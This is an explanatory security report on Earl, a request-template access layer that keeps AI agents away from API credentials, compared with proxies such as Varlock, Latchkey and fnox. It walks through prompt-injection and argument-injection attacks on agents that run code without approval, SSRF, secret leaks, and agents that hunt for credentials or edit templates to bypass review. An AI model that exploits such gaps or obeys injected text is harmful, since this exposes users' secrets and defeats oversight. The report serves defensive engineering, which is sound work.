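Earl loads the template and checks the values against it. According to Earl's *Commands*, a missing required parameter or a value of the wrong type causes an error before any request goes out. The type check excludes very little here because all three parameters are plain text. Earl also checks that the keychain contains a secret called github.token. Then it asks a person to type YES, unless the caller or the operator has turned that prompt off.

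Next, Earl reads the token from the keychain and fills in the gaps inside its own process, so the agent's command never contains the token. Earl's *Templates* adds that Earl parses the file before it fills in any values. The body's single field is therefore set before the title is inserted, and a title full of quotation marks and braces can't create a second field or add a header. The title might not remain text, though. When a gap makes up an entire field, Earl interprets the value as JSON, a common format for structured data, so that numbers and true-or-false values keep their type. The owner and the repository name become part of the web address, where an odd value could do more harm, so the template's reviewer has to consider that risk.

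Earl now has a POST request to https://api.github.com/repos/acme/shop/issues with a title in the body and the token in a header. Before connecting, it refuses addresses on private or internal networks and checks the request against an egress allowlist if the operator has written one. Each entry specifies a host, a port and the beginning of a path, as Earl's *Hardening* describes. Without an allowlist, Earl can contact any public host. It follows up to five redirects by default, whereas OpenClaw's proxy follows none.

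Earl opens the encrypted connection to GitHub itself, so it needs no placeholder and no certificate authority of its own. It also avoids the problem proxies have with programs that reject their certificates. Database logins are simpler too, because Earl takes the connection details from the keychain and logs in as the database's client. Nobody has to write a proxy that imitates a database server the way sproxy does.

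GitHub replies with a JSON description of the new issue. Earl decodes it, masks any secret it recognises, and returns a line such as "Opened issue 214: https://github.com/acme/shop/issues/214". That line enters the agent's context.

A caller on the command line can add `--json` to receive the raw JSON instead of the formatted output line, and Earl's own instructions for agents that call it from a shell routinely include this option. A template author therefore can't rely on the output line alone to keep part of a response from the model.

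### Three degrees of control

Varlock and Imbue's Latchkey both offer an option between host binding and templates, in which the agent still writes the request but the access layer also checks its method and path.

With Latchkey, the agent sends web requests through the command "latchkey curl". Imbue's *Permissions* explains that Latchkey compares each request with a file of rules, which describe requests by domain, method and path pattern. One rule allows only GET requests for the issues of a single repository. Latchkey checks the rules from top to bottom, and the first one that covers the service determines whether the request is allowed. If no rule covers the request, Latchkey rejects it.

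Such rules can be quite precise, though this takes some effort. In an example for Cloudflare's API, the agent may change or delete a single DNS record (DNS translates host names into network addresses) but may not send a delete request to the address for the whole set of records. When the agent lists the records, the rules accept only eight named query parameters.

Varlock's *Proxy routing rules* describes one mechanism for both host binding and finer control. A rule that names only a domain binds a secret to that host. The developer can add paths and methods, for instance to let an agent use the payment service Stripe while blocking refunds and payouts. By default, Varlock forwards requests that match no rule, but without the secret. A strict mode blocks them.

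A proxy that checks paths must interpret them the same way the service does, or it may approve one operation while the service carries out another. Varlock therefore converts each path to a standard form, checks that form against the rules and sends that same form to the service. It rejects requests with ambiguous paths. It ignores the query string when matching requests to rules.

The table compares what remains for the agent to decide, with github.create_issue as the template.

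| Part of the request | Host binding only | Rules on host, path and method | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Any host on the secret's list | Any host the rules allow | Fixed |
| Method | Agent chooses | Any method the rules allow | Fixed: POST |
| Path | Agent chooses | Any path that fits the pattern | Agent chooses only the owner and the repository |
| Query string | Agent chooses | Varlock: agent chooses. Latchkey: rules can limit the parameter names | Fixed: none |
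| Other headers | Agent chooses | Agent chooses | Fixed |
| Body | Agent chooses | Agent chooses | Agent chooses only the title |
| Position of the secret | Usually the agent, by placing the placeholder | Varlock: the agent, within the places the rule allows | Fixed |

A path rule that allows POST requests to /repos/acme/shop/issues limits the agent to creating issues in that repository, but the agent still writes the whole request body. According to GitHub, this operation requires a title and accepts optional fields, such as the text of the issue. The agent can fill in any of these under the path rule, whereas the template sends only a title.

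The template is looser than Imbue's example rule about where the agent can open issues, though. It takes the owner and repository as parameters, so the agent can open an issue anywhere the token permits, including a public repository that strangers read. Imbue's rule prevents this by naming its repository. Earl's users can set the same limit by writing acme/shop into the template's address and deleting the two parameters, or by adding that path to the egress allowlist. Templates don't necessarily allow fewer requests than path rules, because much depends on which parts the template's author has fixed.

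Path rules are even more limited with GraphQL, a query language that many web services use. Clients send both queries, which read data, and mutations, which change it, to one address by POST, as Earl's *GraphQL* describes. A rule that checks only the method and path must therefore allow both or neither. A template can store the text of one query and let the agent supply only the values in it.

Templates take more work than patterns to allow the same operations. One pattern can allow every read operation of a service, and Latchkey comes with ready-made rules of this kind for Slack, Gmail and others. With templates, someone has to write each operation, and the agent can't perform any that nobody foresaw.

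### Prepared statements, forced commands and stored queries

Database programmers have long separated commands from their values in a similar way. If a program that looks up users by status pastes the status into the text of an SQL query, the database parses the combined text, and any SQL in the value becomes part of the command. This is SQL injection, the attack that prompt injection is named after. With a prepared statement, the program sends the query with a numbered placeholder, as in "WHERE status = $1", and passes the value separately. The database treats the value as data whatever it contains.

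Earl's SQL templates use this mechanism directly, as long as the template's author lists the values as parameters instead of inserting them into the query's text. A web request has no separate channel for values, so Earl gets a similar effect by parsing the template before filling it in.

A prepared statement stops a value from changing the query's structure, but it doesn't check whether the value is the right one. A program that passes the wrong customer number gets the wrong customer's orders. Similarly, github.create_issue keeps the title in the title field but lets the agent write anything there.

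SSH, the remote login protocol, has a more rigid version of the idea called a forced command. A server's administrator can attach a command to a key that the server accepts. *Safely restrict commands through SSH* (Solène, 2018) explains that a user with that key can run only that command and can't open a normal login session. In Solène's example, the command reports how long the server has been running.

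When an SSH key has a command attached to it, the server runs that command even if the client requests a different one. OpenBSD's *forcecommand.sh* (2023), a test for the widely used OpenSSH version of SSH, checks this behavior. The key's attached command is "true", which only reports success, and the client requests "false", which only reports failure. The test passes only if the client gets a success back.

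A forced command of this kind resembles a template without parameters, but the service itself enforces it, so someone who steals the key can run only that command. An Earl template usually relies on an ordinary token with all the rights GitHub gave it, and the template limits its use only while requests go through Earl.

Some GraphQL services store approved queries in advance and accept only a query's identifier and the values for its variables. Earl's GraphQL templates apply the same restriction on the caller's side. For example, a template might contain a query for a repository's star count and let the agent supply only the repository's owner and name. GitHub would still accept any other query sent with the token, so here too the limit depends on Earl being the only program that can use the token.

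### The action-selector pattern

Researchers have also proposed predefined actions as a defence against prompt injection. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while agents and their defences depend on current language models. They ask instead what useful agents people can build by accepting some limits. Their guiding rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Their six designs follow this rule to different degrees.

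In the action-selector pattern described by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the model translates a user's request into one or more calls from a fixed list, and the results of those calls never return to the model. The actions can include gaps for the model to fill, such as placeholders in an SQL query. A customer service chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the page for changing a password. Instructions hidden in an order record can't mislead the model, because the model never reads the record. A hostile customer could still put instructions in the request itself. To deal with that, the researchers suggest deleting the customer's message from the context before the model writes its reply.

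Earl matches the first half of this pattern, since its templates form a fixed list of actions and the model picks one and fills in the values. But Earl returns the service's response to the model that made the call. An agent that lists a repository's open issues receives titles written by strangers, which can influence which template it calls next and with what values. The argument that action selectors are immune to injected text in results therefore doesn't apply to Earl, even though every request the agent makes through it follows a template.

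A template's author can bring Earl closer to the action-selector pattern by returning less. Earl's *Templates* contains two versions of a search for GitHub issues. One returns everything that GitHub found, while the other returns only the number of issues, which can't carry a stranger's instructions. Unless the caller asks for the raw JSON, github.create_issue returns a line containing only a number and an address, which is nearly as safe. But an agent that sees only counts and addresses can't summarise a bug report or answer a question about one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the pattern in only two of their ten case studies, an assistant for managing files and the customer service chatbot.

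Another of their designs, called plan-then-execute, does let the model read results. The agent lists its calls before it sees any untrusted data, and must then keep to that list. In the researchers' example, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to the user's boss. The assistant plans to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. Hidden instructions in a calendar entry can't add another call or change the recipient, but they can change what the email says.

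Earl doesn't make an agent follow a plan, but the program that runs the agent could, using Earl's templates as the permitted calls. For example, the plan might be to read the latest error reports and then call github.create_issue for acme/shop. Text planted in an error report could still determine the issue's title, but it could not send the issue to another repository.

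## What must a reviewer check in a template?

A request template restricts an agent only as tightly as its author wrote it. Earl's security model trusts templates but not arguments, the values an agent supplies for a template's parameters. Earl carries out whatever a template specifies because its developers assume that engineers wrote the file and that only authorised people can change it. Arguments come from a model that may have read a hostile web page or support ticket, so an attacker could have chosen the value of any parameter.

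A reviewer has to confirm that the fixed parts of a template work as described, and then determine the worst that any value of each parameter could do. Judging the parameters is usually harder because a value's effect depends on which program eventually interprets it.

### Parameters in a shell script

The front page of an early version of Earl, brwse's *earl 0.4.1* (brwse is the account that published the project at the time), shows a template that reports how much disk space a folder uses. It runs this script:

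```
script = "du -sh {{ args.path }}"
```

Earl inserts the agent's path into the script and passes the script to a shell, the program that interprets command lines. Shells give special meanings to semicolons, dollar signs and other characters, so a path that contains them can add a second command that no reviewer has seen. The example switches off the script's network access, which limits the damage.

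Earl's *Hardening* guide now warns against this very line. It passes the value through an environment variable instead:

```
script = "du -sh \"$EARL_PATH\""
env    = { EARL_PATH = "{{ args.path }}" }
```

The shell now parses the script before it substitutes the path, and the double quotes make it treat the path as plain text. Without them, the shell would split the path at spaces and expand any wildcards in it.

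The program du still has to interpret the path, and like most command-line programs, it treats an argument that starts with a hyphen as an option, not a file name. Some programs have options that write files or start other programs, so a value that selects one of those options can run code even if it contains no special shell characters.

### What Trail of Bits found in three agents

This fault is called argument injection. The security company Trail of Bits found it in three popular AI agents, as described in *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (October 2025). RCE stands for remote code execution, which means an attacker can run code of their choice on someone else's machine. The company did not name the products because it was still coordinating disclosure.

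All three agents asked a person to approve risky actions but let certain familiar tools run without approval. These tools search files, show a project's history or run its tests, and are faster and better tested than anything an agent's developers would write themselves. In each product, Trail of Bits used a single prompt to run its own code without triggering the approval step.

One agent allowed a command for running tests with any options, including one that names another program to start. Another agent's developers blocked the best-known options that start programs, and the agent asked before creating files. But two other approved commands had unrestricted options that let one write a file and the other run it.

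The remaining agent is the closest to a reviewed template. Its model couldn't write commands. It could only give a file-search tool a search text, and prewritten code built the command from that text. The code put the text where the search program also accepts options, so the program treated text written like an option as an option.

Trail of Bits believes the fault is common in agents that can run commands, but three products are too few to estimate a rate. The finding does show that a reviewer can learn little about what an approved command can do from its name. The company adds that the same prompts work when hidden in code comments, repositories or log output, so the attacker doesn't have to be the user.

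Trail of Bits mainly recommends a sandbox, to limit what any code that runs can reach. Where a sandbox isn't possible, it recommends code that validates the input and builds the command, which it considers much better than a list of safe commands. That code should start the program directly, without a shell, and put two hyphens before the agent's value, because many programs treat everything after them as ordinary arguments. Trail of Bits has little faith in filters for dangerous options, because common utilities have hundreds of options between them and a filter's author would need to understand them all.

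An Earl shell template can't avoid the shell, but it can use the separator, which the example in *Hardening* omits:

```
script = "du -sh -- \"$EARL_PATH\""
```

By default, Earl's sandbox gives a script no network access and no paths it may write to. Limits on running time and output size apply only if the author sets them. Earl's *Template Schema* also lists settings to limit memory and processor time, but none to restrict which files a script may read. A reviewer should therefore assume that an unrestricted path parameter can name any file that the script's account can open. The risk is much greater for a command that prints file contents than for one that only reports file sizes.

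### Parameters in a database query

Prepared statements protect values such as a customer number or a status, but databases don't accept table or column names as parameters. A template author who wants to let the agent choose which column to sort by may therefore insert the column's name into the query's text, where it becomes raw SQL.

*Hardening* advises restricting such names to an explicit list within the template. Earl fills gaps using Jinja, a common template language whose expressions can contain conditions, so the list can be written like this:

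```
query = "SELECT id, name FROM users ORDER BY {{ 'created_at' if args.sort == 'newest' else 'name' }}"
```

Whatever the agent sends, the query contains one of two column names that the reviewer has seen.

Earl can also open the database connection in read-only mode, so that the database rejects any write, even from a stored procedure. This is a good second barrier for queries that should only read. It doesn't prevent injected SQL from reading a different table, and a row cap only limits how much one call returns.

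The sorting example needs a condition because Earl has no simpler way to declare permitted values. Its parameter blocks can specify a type, a default, a description and whether the parameter is required, but not a list of values, a maximum or a length. For example, Earl's *HTTP* guide describes a results-per-page parameter as "max 100". The agent can read this limit, but the type check would accept any whole number.

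FlowMCP, another format for describing agent tools, lets authors list the permitted values of a parameter and set limits on size and length. It leaves out regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, because its developers find that agents handle them poorly.

Choosing a narrow type still helps in Earl. An integer can't contain a quotation mark, a slash or a semicolon, so an issue number declared as an integer is safe in places where one declared as text would need checking.

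### Parameters in a web address

The github.create_issue template inserts the owner and repository into a URL path. There, a slash starts a new path segment, a question mark ends the path, and a hash sign ends the part of the URL that the client sends. A repository name containing one of these characters could turn the request into a different operation, with the GitHub token still attached.

The usual remedy is percent-encoding, which replaces special characters with codes, so that a slash becomes %2F and stays within its segment. Docs.rs' *Crate rune_url_encode*, the documentation for a small encoding library, lists the characters that the relevant internet standard leaves unchanged: letters, digits, hyphens, underscores, full stops and tildes. Encoding therefore doesn't change a segment of two full stops, which software that handles web addresses commonly treats as an instruction to go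 up one level. A careful template encodes each segment and refuses any made up only of full stops.

Earl's field reference describes the address only as a full URL that can contain Jinja expressions, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that inserted values are encoded. The reviewer can check by sending a value that contains a slash to a test server. If an agent needs only three repositories, allowing only those three values makes this test unnecessary.

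The paths in an egress allowlist can catch some template mistakes. The test code in Docs.rs' *earl 0.5.2* (Docs.rs publishes source code and documentation for Rust software) shows that Earl compares whole path segments. An entry for /search/issues allows that path with any query string but rejects /search/issues-archive. But the entries aren't tied to particular templates, so a template with a mistake can still send requests to any path that another template needs.

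Values that belong in the query string can go into a separate block, which keeps them out of the path, but the service may still interpret them. For example, brwse's *CLI Reference*, an older guide to Earl's commands, shows a GitHub search for "repo:rust-lang/rust is:issue E-easy", in which the first term selects a repository. If a template's author tries to limit searches to one repository by putting a term like this before the agent's text, the agent could add a second one, so the reviewer has to know how GitHub handles two.

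Reviewers need to take similar care with file paths. Earl can upload a file as the body of a request, and the example in *Template Schema* lets the agent supply the file's path. If the agent runs under a separate account, as Earl's developers recommend, Earl may well be able to read files that the agent can't. An agent that can supply any path could then have Earl upload those files, which would make Earl a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. The template's author can prevent this by hard-coding the path or by letting the agent choose only from a short list of files.

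A host parameter is the most dangerous kind, because an agent that can fill in the host can choose who receives the credential. Earl's command for storing a secret takes only a name and a value, not a list of hosts as in OpenClaw, so the template has to pair the secret with a host. The egress allowlist limits which hosts the agent can choose, but it doesn't tie secrets to hosts. If GitHub and Stripe are both on the list, a template with a host parameter could send GitHub's token to Stripe.

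The template should therefore spell out the host. If an agent has to choose, for example between a European and an American server, the template can map two short names to two fixed hosts.

### Requests to internal addresses

A host chosen by the agent may also be inside the private network where Earl runs. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker who can't reach an internal service gets a program that can reach it to send the request. agwa.name's *preventing server side request forgery in golang* explains that the internal service may perform a privileged action or return sensitive data because it treats the request as coming from a trusted source. Earl would again be a confused deputy, this time with authority that comes from its place on the network.

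SSRF is particularly serious on cloud machines. On Amazon's EC2, a metadata service gives out credentials over HTTP at an internal address. In 2019, an attacker used SSRF to steal more than 100 million credit applications from the bank Capital One. Even if an agent's keys are safely in a keychain, a template that can fetch any address could open a new route to credentials.

Earl's documentation is inconsistent about whether an operator can turn off its block on internal addresses. *How Earl Works* says that no configuration option disables the block, while *Hardening* describes a setting called allow_private_ips, meant for people who run services such as home automation on their own network.

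The tests for version 0.5.2 show that the setting exists in that version and is off by default. When an operator turns it on, Earl allows addresses on private networks and on the machine itself, but still blocks the metadata address 169.254.169.254. The table lists the main address ranges in the documentation and the setting's effect on them.

| Addresses | What they lead to | Default | With allow_private_ips on |
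|---|---|---|---|
| 127.0.0.0/8, ::1 | The machine itself | Refused | Accepted |
| 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16, fc00::/7 | Private networks | Refused | Accepted, apart from the metadata address below |
| 169.254.0.0/16, fe80::/10 | The directly connected network, including the metadata service at 169.254.169.254 | Refused | Refused |
| fd00:ec2::254 | Amazon's metadata service over IPv6, the newer kind of internet address | Refused | Refused |
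| 100.64.0.0/10 | Addresses shared inside providers' networks | Refused | Refused |

The IPv6 metadata address lies inside a range that the setting opens, so Earl must make an exception for it. *Hardening* states that it does, but the tests check only the IPv4 address. Earl has also had a later release since then, recorded in Docs.rs' *earl 0.6.4*. An operator who depends on the block can test the installed version by pointing a harmless template at a blocked address. Earl should return an error before it connects.

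A single switch for all private addresses is crude, because someone who needs one home server also opens access to every other device on the network. *Config v1.3.10* for LibreChat, an open-source chat application, describes narrower exceptions. Each must name a port and either a host or an address, so it covers a single service.

Earl's block on private address ranges also doesn't clearly cover every kind of template. *Hardening* lists web requests, GraphQL, gRPC (a protocol for calling functions on another machine) and OAuth token fetches, and adds that shell scripts can't reach those ranges either. It doesn't mention browser steps, but in one example in the field reference, the agent supplies the address a browser opens. A reviewer should be suspicious of any browser template that lets the agent choose the address.

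**Why the checked address must be the one used**

Most requests contain a host name, which the program must look up in the domain name system (DNS). Anyone who owns a domain can make a name under it point to a private address, so checking the name's text isn't enough. Earl's code for this step, which Docs.rs also publishes for version 0.5.2, looks up the name and refuses the request if any address in the answer is in a blocked range.

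The access company Permit says in *Security* that its proxy first rejects internal addresses written directly into the request, including ones in unusual notations, and names with endings such as ".internal". The proxy looks up a name only after a rule has allowed the request, and then checks all the resulting addresses.

A gap remains if the program looks the name up again when it connects. The domain's owner can answer with a public address for the check and a private one for the connection, a trick called DNS rebinding. Nette's *SSRF Protection*, part of the documentation of a web framework, closes the gap by having the program keep the addresses that passed and connect only to those, which is called pinning the address. Permit's proxy also pins addresses, as does a URL-fetching function in FastMCP, a framework for MCP servers.

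Pinning raises a problem because the service needs the host name to select the right site, and the client needs it to check the site's certificate. Douwe Maan handled this in the code-hosting program GitLab by connecting to the checked address but sending the original host name in both the request and the first message of the encrypted connection.

Redirects can reopen the gap. Source code comments in keyhog-verifier, another open-source program that guards against SSRF, describe how this happened. Docs.rs' *keyhog-verifier 0.5.4* notes that the program checked only the first lookup and then looked the name up again to connect, until an audit led to a fix. But the fix pinned only the original host, so a redirect could still lead to an unchecked private address. According to Docs.rs' *keyhog-verifier 0.5.38*, this remained possible until 26 May 2026, when the developers stopped the program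 from following redirects.

Earl's lookup code returns the addresses that passed, which pinning requires, but *How Earl Works* and *Hardening* don't mention pinning. Docs.rs' *Module executor* lists a function that sends a request with a "host validator" and follows redirects. This suggests that Earl checks hosts, but it doesn't show which address Earl connects to. For most templates, whether Earl pins addresses matters much less if the reviewer requires a fixed host and turns off redirects in the template's transport settings, because an attacker would then need control over the service's own domain.

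### The parts without parameters

A template without parameters can also be dangerous. Its author may have mislabeled it as "read" or "write", for example, and Earl's list of validation checks doesn't include comparing the label with the operation. A command that deletes something but is labeled "read" would run without the confirmation prompt, so the reviewer has to compare the label with the method and address.

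The reviewer also has to check that the secret belongs with the host, as Docker's users do when they approve a kit. If a GitHub token is paired with an unfamiliar host, the reviewer should stop the review.

One command can contain several operations. Earl supports environments, such as "staging" for a test system and "production" for the real one, and each can replace the default operation entirely. The caller can select an environment with a command-line option, so a reviewer who reads only the default operation may miss the one that runs.

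The template's description also needs checking, because the model reads it. Earl's developers cite a 2025 demonstration by researchers at Invariant Labs that descriptions of MCP tools can contain hidden instructions to read private files. Earl passes its templates' summaries and descriptions to the model in much the same way, so in a template from a stranger, that text deserves as much suspicion as the web address.

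### Handwritten, imported and generated templates

Earl's later front page says that a human wrote every part of the request except the parameter values. But Earl also supports two ways to get a template that nobody on the team wrote.

One way to add a template is to import it. Earl's *Commands* describes a command that downloads a template from an HTTPS address and saves it either in the current project or in a folder shared by all projects. According to the earlier *CLI Reference*, the command also accepted unencrypted HTTP, which lets anyone on the network path alter the file. Ready-made templates are convenient, and brwse 0.4.1 already offered them for 25 services.

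The example in *Commands* imports a file from the main branch of Earl's repository, so it gets whatever version is latest at that moment. Two people who run the same command a month apart may get different templates. The command's only listed option sets where to save the file, and none is listed for checking the download against a known fingerprint. A team can get the same certainty by pinning the version, for instance with a URL that contains a specific commit's identifier. The team can also add the downloaded file to its own repository and review it there. Since Earl keeps a copy, later changes at the source have no effect until someone imports the template again.

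A reviewer also needs to check which folder a template is in, because templates in the current project take precedence over shared ones. A project downloaded from elsewhere may contain its own version of a command that the team has already reviewed.

The other way is to have a coding agent write the template. The user tells Earl what the template should do, and Earl sends this to the agent with a description of the template format. The documentation's example starts Claude Code with an option that skips its permission prompts. In the quick start for version 0.4.1, the user gave their agent one prompt to fetch instructions from the main branch, install Earl and build the first template.

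When an AI agent generates a template, it drafts the restrictions on its own requests, possibly after reading a service's documentation on the open web. The reviewer therefore has to check the file without assuming that its author had good intentions. A generated template isn't necessarily worse than a handwritten one, and a model that has a description of the format may make fewer syntax errors.

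Earl's validation command finds syntax errors, unknown fields, other format violations, and secrets that a template uses without declaring them. It does not check what the request does, so a template that puts a parameter straight into a shell script can pass validation.

### Changes after the review

Earl's checklist for production use begins with version control, a protected branch and restricted write access. Version control records who changed each line and lets a reviewer see only what differs from the approved version. This helps because changing a single host in a template can redirect a token. A protected branch can require another person to approve a change before it is merged.

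These measures protect the copy in the repository, but Earl uses the template files on the machine where it runs. Its validation checks don't compare those files with an approved version. If someone changes a file, Earl loads the new text the next time the agent calls the command, so an agent that can edit the folder can avoid review entirely. A team can reduce this risk by installing templates only from the protected branch and disallowing local edits.

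A service can also change what a request does or returns while the approved template stays the same. It might give an old address a new function or include more personal data in its response. Some services let clients name an API version in the address or a header, so a template can keep requests on the same version, at least until the service withdraws it.

If a gRPC template doesn't include a description of the service's functions and messages, Earl requests one from the service. The template's author can instead store a description file alongside the template, so that a reviewer can read the interface Earl will use. The service can still change what a function does without changing its interface.

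### How reliably people catch these faults

The cases above give some reason for caution about human review. Earl's developers warn against inserting a parameter into a shell script, yet their own front page did so in February 2026, and their field reference still has an example that inserts a file name directly into a script. The agent developers who filtered dangerous options knew about argument injection but missed two commands. In keyhog-verifier, a fix prompted by an audit left a related hole open.

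People wrote these cases up because something had gone wrong, so they can't show what share of faults a review catches. They do suggest that even specialists can easily overlook these faults, partly because the dangerous line looks ordinary and works correctly with every normal value. Testing the template only on a typical folder or repository therefore won't reveal the problem. Tests with awkward values, such as a name that contains a slash or starts with a hyphen, are more informative, and a team can repeat them automatically whenever someone changes the template.

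## How can a secret still leak, or the access layer be avoided?

Even a carefully reviewed template gives little protection if the agent learns the credential or can reach the service without the access layer. These two failures need different remedies. A secret can leak through a response, an error message or a log even when the access layer sends the request as intended. An agent may also bypass the access layer by using another credential that works, without ever seeing that secret.

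### When a service repeats the secret

Once a service has received a credential, the access layer can't control what the service does with it. For example, an echo service, which developers sometimes use to test their programs, returns whatever request it receives. Without a host allowlist, an attacker who fully controlled the application could send a request through Tokenizer (2023), Fly.io's proxy, to an echo service and read the decrypted secret in the reply. Tokenizer's documentation gives this risk as the reason for the allowlist.

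Host binding doesn't help if the approved host sends the secret back in its response. OpenAI's guide to its hosted containers includes an example that binds a dummy secret, debug-secret-123, to httpbin.org, a public testing site. The example tells the model to send the secret to an address on that site that returns the request's headers, and to report what it sees. Because the site is approved, OpenAI's helper program adds the real value to the request, and httpbin.org sends it back.

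OpenAI states that raw secrets don't appear in anything the model sees. In this example, that can be true only if something masks the secret in the response before it reaches the model. The guide doesn't mention masking or show the model's answer. A developer can safely check whether the secret is masked by running the example, since the secret is worthless.

Few people would bind a valuable key to a testing site, but ordinary services can also return credentials in their responses. A debugging page may show the request it received, and an account page may display the customer's current API key. With host binding alone, the agent can request any such page on an approved host. A template prevents this by fixing the address, as long as that address doesn't lead to such a page.

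Error messages can also leak secrets. A program that can't connect to a database may quote the connection address, which often includes the password. Earl therefore searches SQL error messages for secrets before showing them to the caller.

### Redirects

When a service replies with a redirect, it tells the client to repeat the request at another address, and the client may send the credential there too. OpenClaw's proxy leaves the new request to the client, which holds only a placeholder. According to *Credential proxy*, the proxy in fnox, an open-source program for managing secrets, checks every request and inserts a secret only if the domain, method, path and header all match a rule. It therefore doesn't add the secret to a request redirected to an unlisted host, and by default it refuses the request.

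Earl follows redirects itself while holding the real credential, so a redirect to another host could leak it. Many web client libraries drop the standard authorization header when the host changes, but they can't detect an API key in a custom header. Earl's description of its security layers doesn't cover redirects. If a template sends its key in a custom header, the safest choice is to turn redirects off.

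A redirect can also expose a key to the agent if the access layer put that key in the web address. Services often redirect a client to a slightly different version of the requested address and copy the query string into it, so a key in the query string also appears in the reply. fnox avoids this by inserting secrets only in headers.

### What redaction can recognise

Redaction removes known secret values from a response before the agent sees it. If a response repeats a secret, fnox replaces it with the original placeholder, and Earl replaces it with "[REDACTED]".

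Earl searches for six forms of each secret that has at least six characters. The table shows them for an invented secret, k7?pQ+9z.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw | k7?pQ+9z |
| Base64, standard | azc/cFErOXo= |
| Base64, safe for web addresses | azc_cFErOXo= |
| Hexadecimal, lower case | 6b373f70512b397a |
| Hexadecimal, upper case | 6B373F70512B397A |
| URL-encoded | k7%3FpQ%2B9z |

Earl replaces the longest matches first, so a short match doesn't leave part of a longer one visible. It applies the same search to the raw JSON that callers can request with `--json`.

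This kind of search can find a secret only in the forms its developers anticipated. Earl's developers call redaction "a defense-in-depth measure, not a guarantee" and say it may miss a secret in an encoding Earl doesn't recognise, or one that a service splits across several fields. It may also miss part of a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common type of access token made of several encoded parts. If a response contains only the part with the user's details, that part won't match the whole token. It can't serve as a credential without the token's signature, but it may reveal who the user is.

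The search can miss a password sent with Basic authentication, which encodes the user name and password together in Base64. Base64 works on three bytes at a time, so the password usually looks different in this encoding than when it is encoded alone. If a service repeated the header, the password in it might not match any of the six listed forms, and Earl would have to search for the encoded pair as well.

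Redaction also misses secrets that the access layer hasn't stored. Earl looks only for the secrets it used in the current call. If an operation creates a new API key, the service returns a value that Earl has never stored and so can't redact. The agent would receive a working credential unless the template's author left the key out of the result, and even then a caller could get it by requesting the raw JSON.

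The agent can also receive a secret by a path that redaction doesn't cover. For example, a small wrapper called secretsh fills secrets into an agent's commands and masks them in the printed output. Its documentation warns that it doesn't mask them in files the command writes, which the agent may be able to open later.

### Logs and traces

The access layer handles every real credential, so if it writes them to its logs, those logs can become a second, less protected store of them. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source AI gateway, has had this problem. An AI gateway passes requests from applications and agents to many model providers, and holds the providers' keys so that callers don't need them.

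LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a leak through guardrails, which are checks that an operator adds to screen requests or responses. LiteLLM logged what each guardrail returned. If a custom guardrail returned the complete request data instead of a short verdict, the log entry included the request's authorization header in plain text. The header could then appear in LiteLLM's spending records and in traces, the detailed records companies use to monitor software. Anyone with access to those records could see the credentials, though the leak didn't give outsiders access. LiteLLM fixed the fault in version 1.82.3 and told affected users to replace their credentials.

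Software around the gateway can also record secrets. Until version 0.28.0, a tracing library from Braintrust could record API keys, authorization headers and AWS session tokens if an application passed them directly in a LiteLLM call. A vulnerability record published by Intruder describes an older fault in LiteLLM's masking, which hid only the first five characters of an API key and wrote the rest to the log.

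Agents can put credentials into logs too. LiteLLM found that in certain situations Claude Code included the user's GitHub token in a response body, as reported in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year, users urged to rotate credentials* (2026). A gateway that logs response bodies then stores a token it was never supposed to manage.

These leaks mostly expose secrets to administrators and monitoring companies. But people also ask agents to find out why a request failed, and those agents may well read the gateway's logs.

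fnox takes the simpler approach of not recording sensitive fields in the first place. Its audit log contains each request's method, domain and path, and shows which secret the proxy inserted. It never contains headers, bodies or secret values. That makes some errors harder to diagnose, but nobody has to predict every form in which a secret might appear.

### Programs that run as the same user

All these leaks occur after the access layer has used a secret. An agent may also get the secret from where the access layer stores it.

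Daniele Polencic, who described the coding agent that called Gmail directly, argues that a secret can't be hidden from a process that runs as the same user. Operating systems give most permissions to user accounts, not to individual programs, so if the access layer and the agent run under one account, the agent can generally read any file that the access layer can. On many systems it can also read the environment variables of other programs running under that account. Encrypting the secret doesn't solve the problem, because the access layer needs the decryption key, and the agent can usually get that key the same way.

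The operating system's keychain protects secrets better than a file does, but how much better depends on the system. macOS can restrict an entry to particular programs and ask the user before another program reads it. On Windows and many Linux desktops, any program the user runs can generally request the stored passwords once the user has logged in.

Earl's developers claim that an agent with full shell access to the earl program still can't read the secret values, which seems to contradict Polencic. The claim is plausible if it covers only what earl's own commands return. The command for looking up a secret returns its name and dates but not its value. The part of a template that formats the output can't refer to secrets, and redaction catches most accidental echoes.

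But an agent with a shell can run programs besides earl, and may be able to use one to query the keychain. It may also be able to edit a template, which would let it extract secrets, according to the same page of Earl's documentation. Earl can't stop an agent with shell access from reading secrets and calling services freely unless the operator also isolates the agent from the keychain, the templates and the network. The introduction to the early version published by brwse overstated this protection by saying that Earl "eliminates that risk".

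fnox's developers are more cautious about their own proxy. They say that it "is not a sandbox" and that a process running as the same user can ignore the proxy settings, read fnox's configuration or ask fnox for the secret directly. secretsh's documentation similarly says that the wrapper doesn't protect the file where the secrets are stored.

These programs are still useful under a shared account because they prevent accidental leaks. The credential stays out of the agent's context during normal work, in many cases even if a developer has left in a print statement. But they can't stop an agent that looks for the credential, whether because of an injected instruction or because it is trying to get past an error.

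### Separating the agent from the access layer

As a remedy, Earl's developers recommend giving the agent its own user account. But a program normally runs with the permissions of the account that starts it, so if the agent's account starts earl, earl can open only a keychain that the agent's account can also open. The agent might be unable to change the shared templates, but the secrets would be no better protected than before. Earl also looks for templates in the current project's folder, and anyone using a command line can choose which folder that is.

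Running Earl as a service under a separate account is safer. Earl can act as an MCP server over HTTP, so the agent can connect to it and send only a template's name and parameters. The service's account then owns the keychain and templates, and the agent's account needs no access to either.

File permissions restrict the agent only if it runs under a separate account. Earl's documentation gives commands that close the configuration folder to everyone except its owner. An agent running as the owner keeps its access and could reverse the commands anyway. Under another account, the agent can't add an outside host to the egress allowlist or redirect a token by changing one line of a template.

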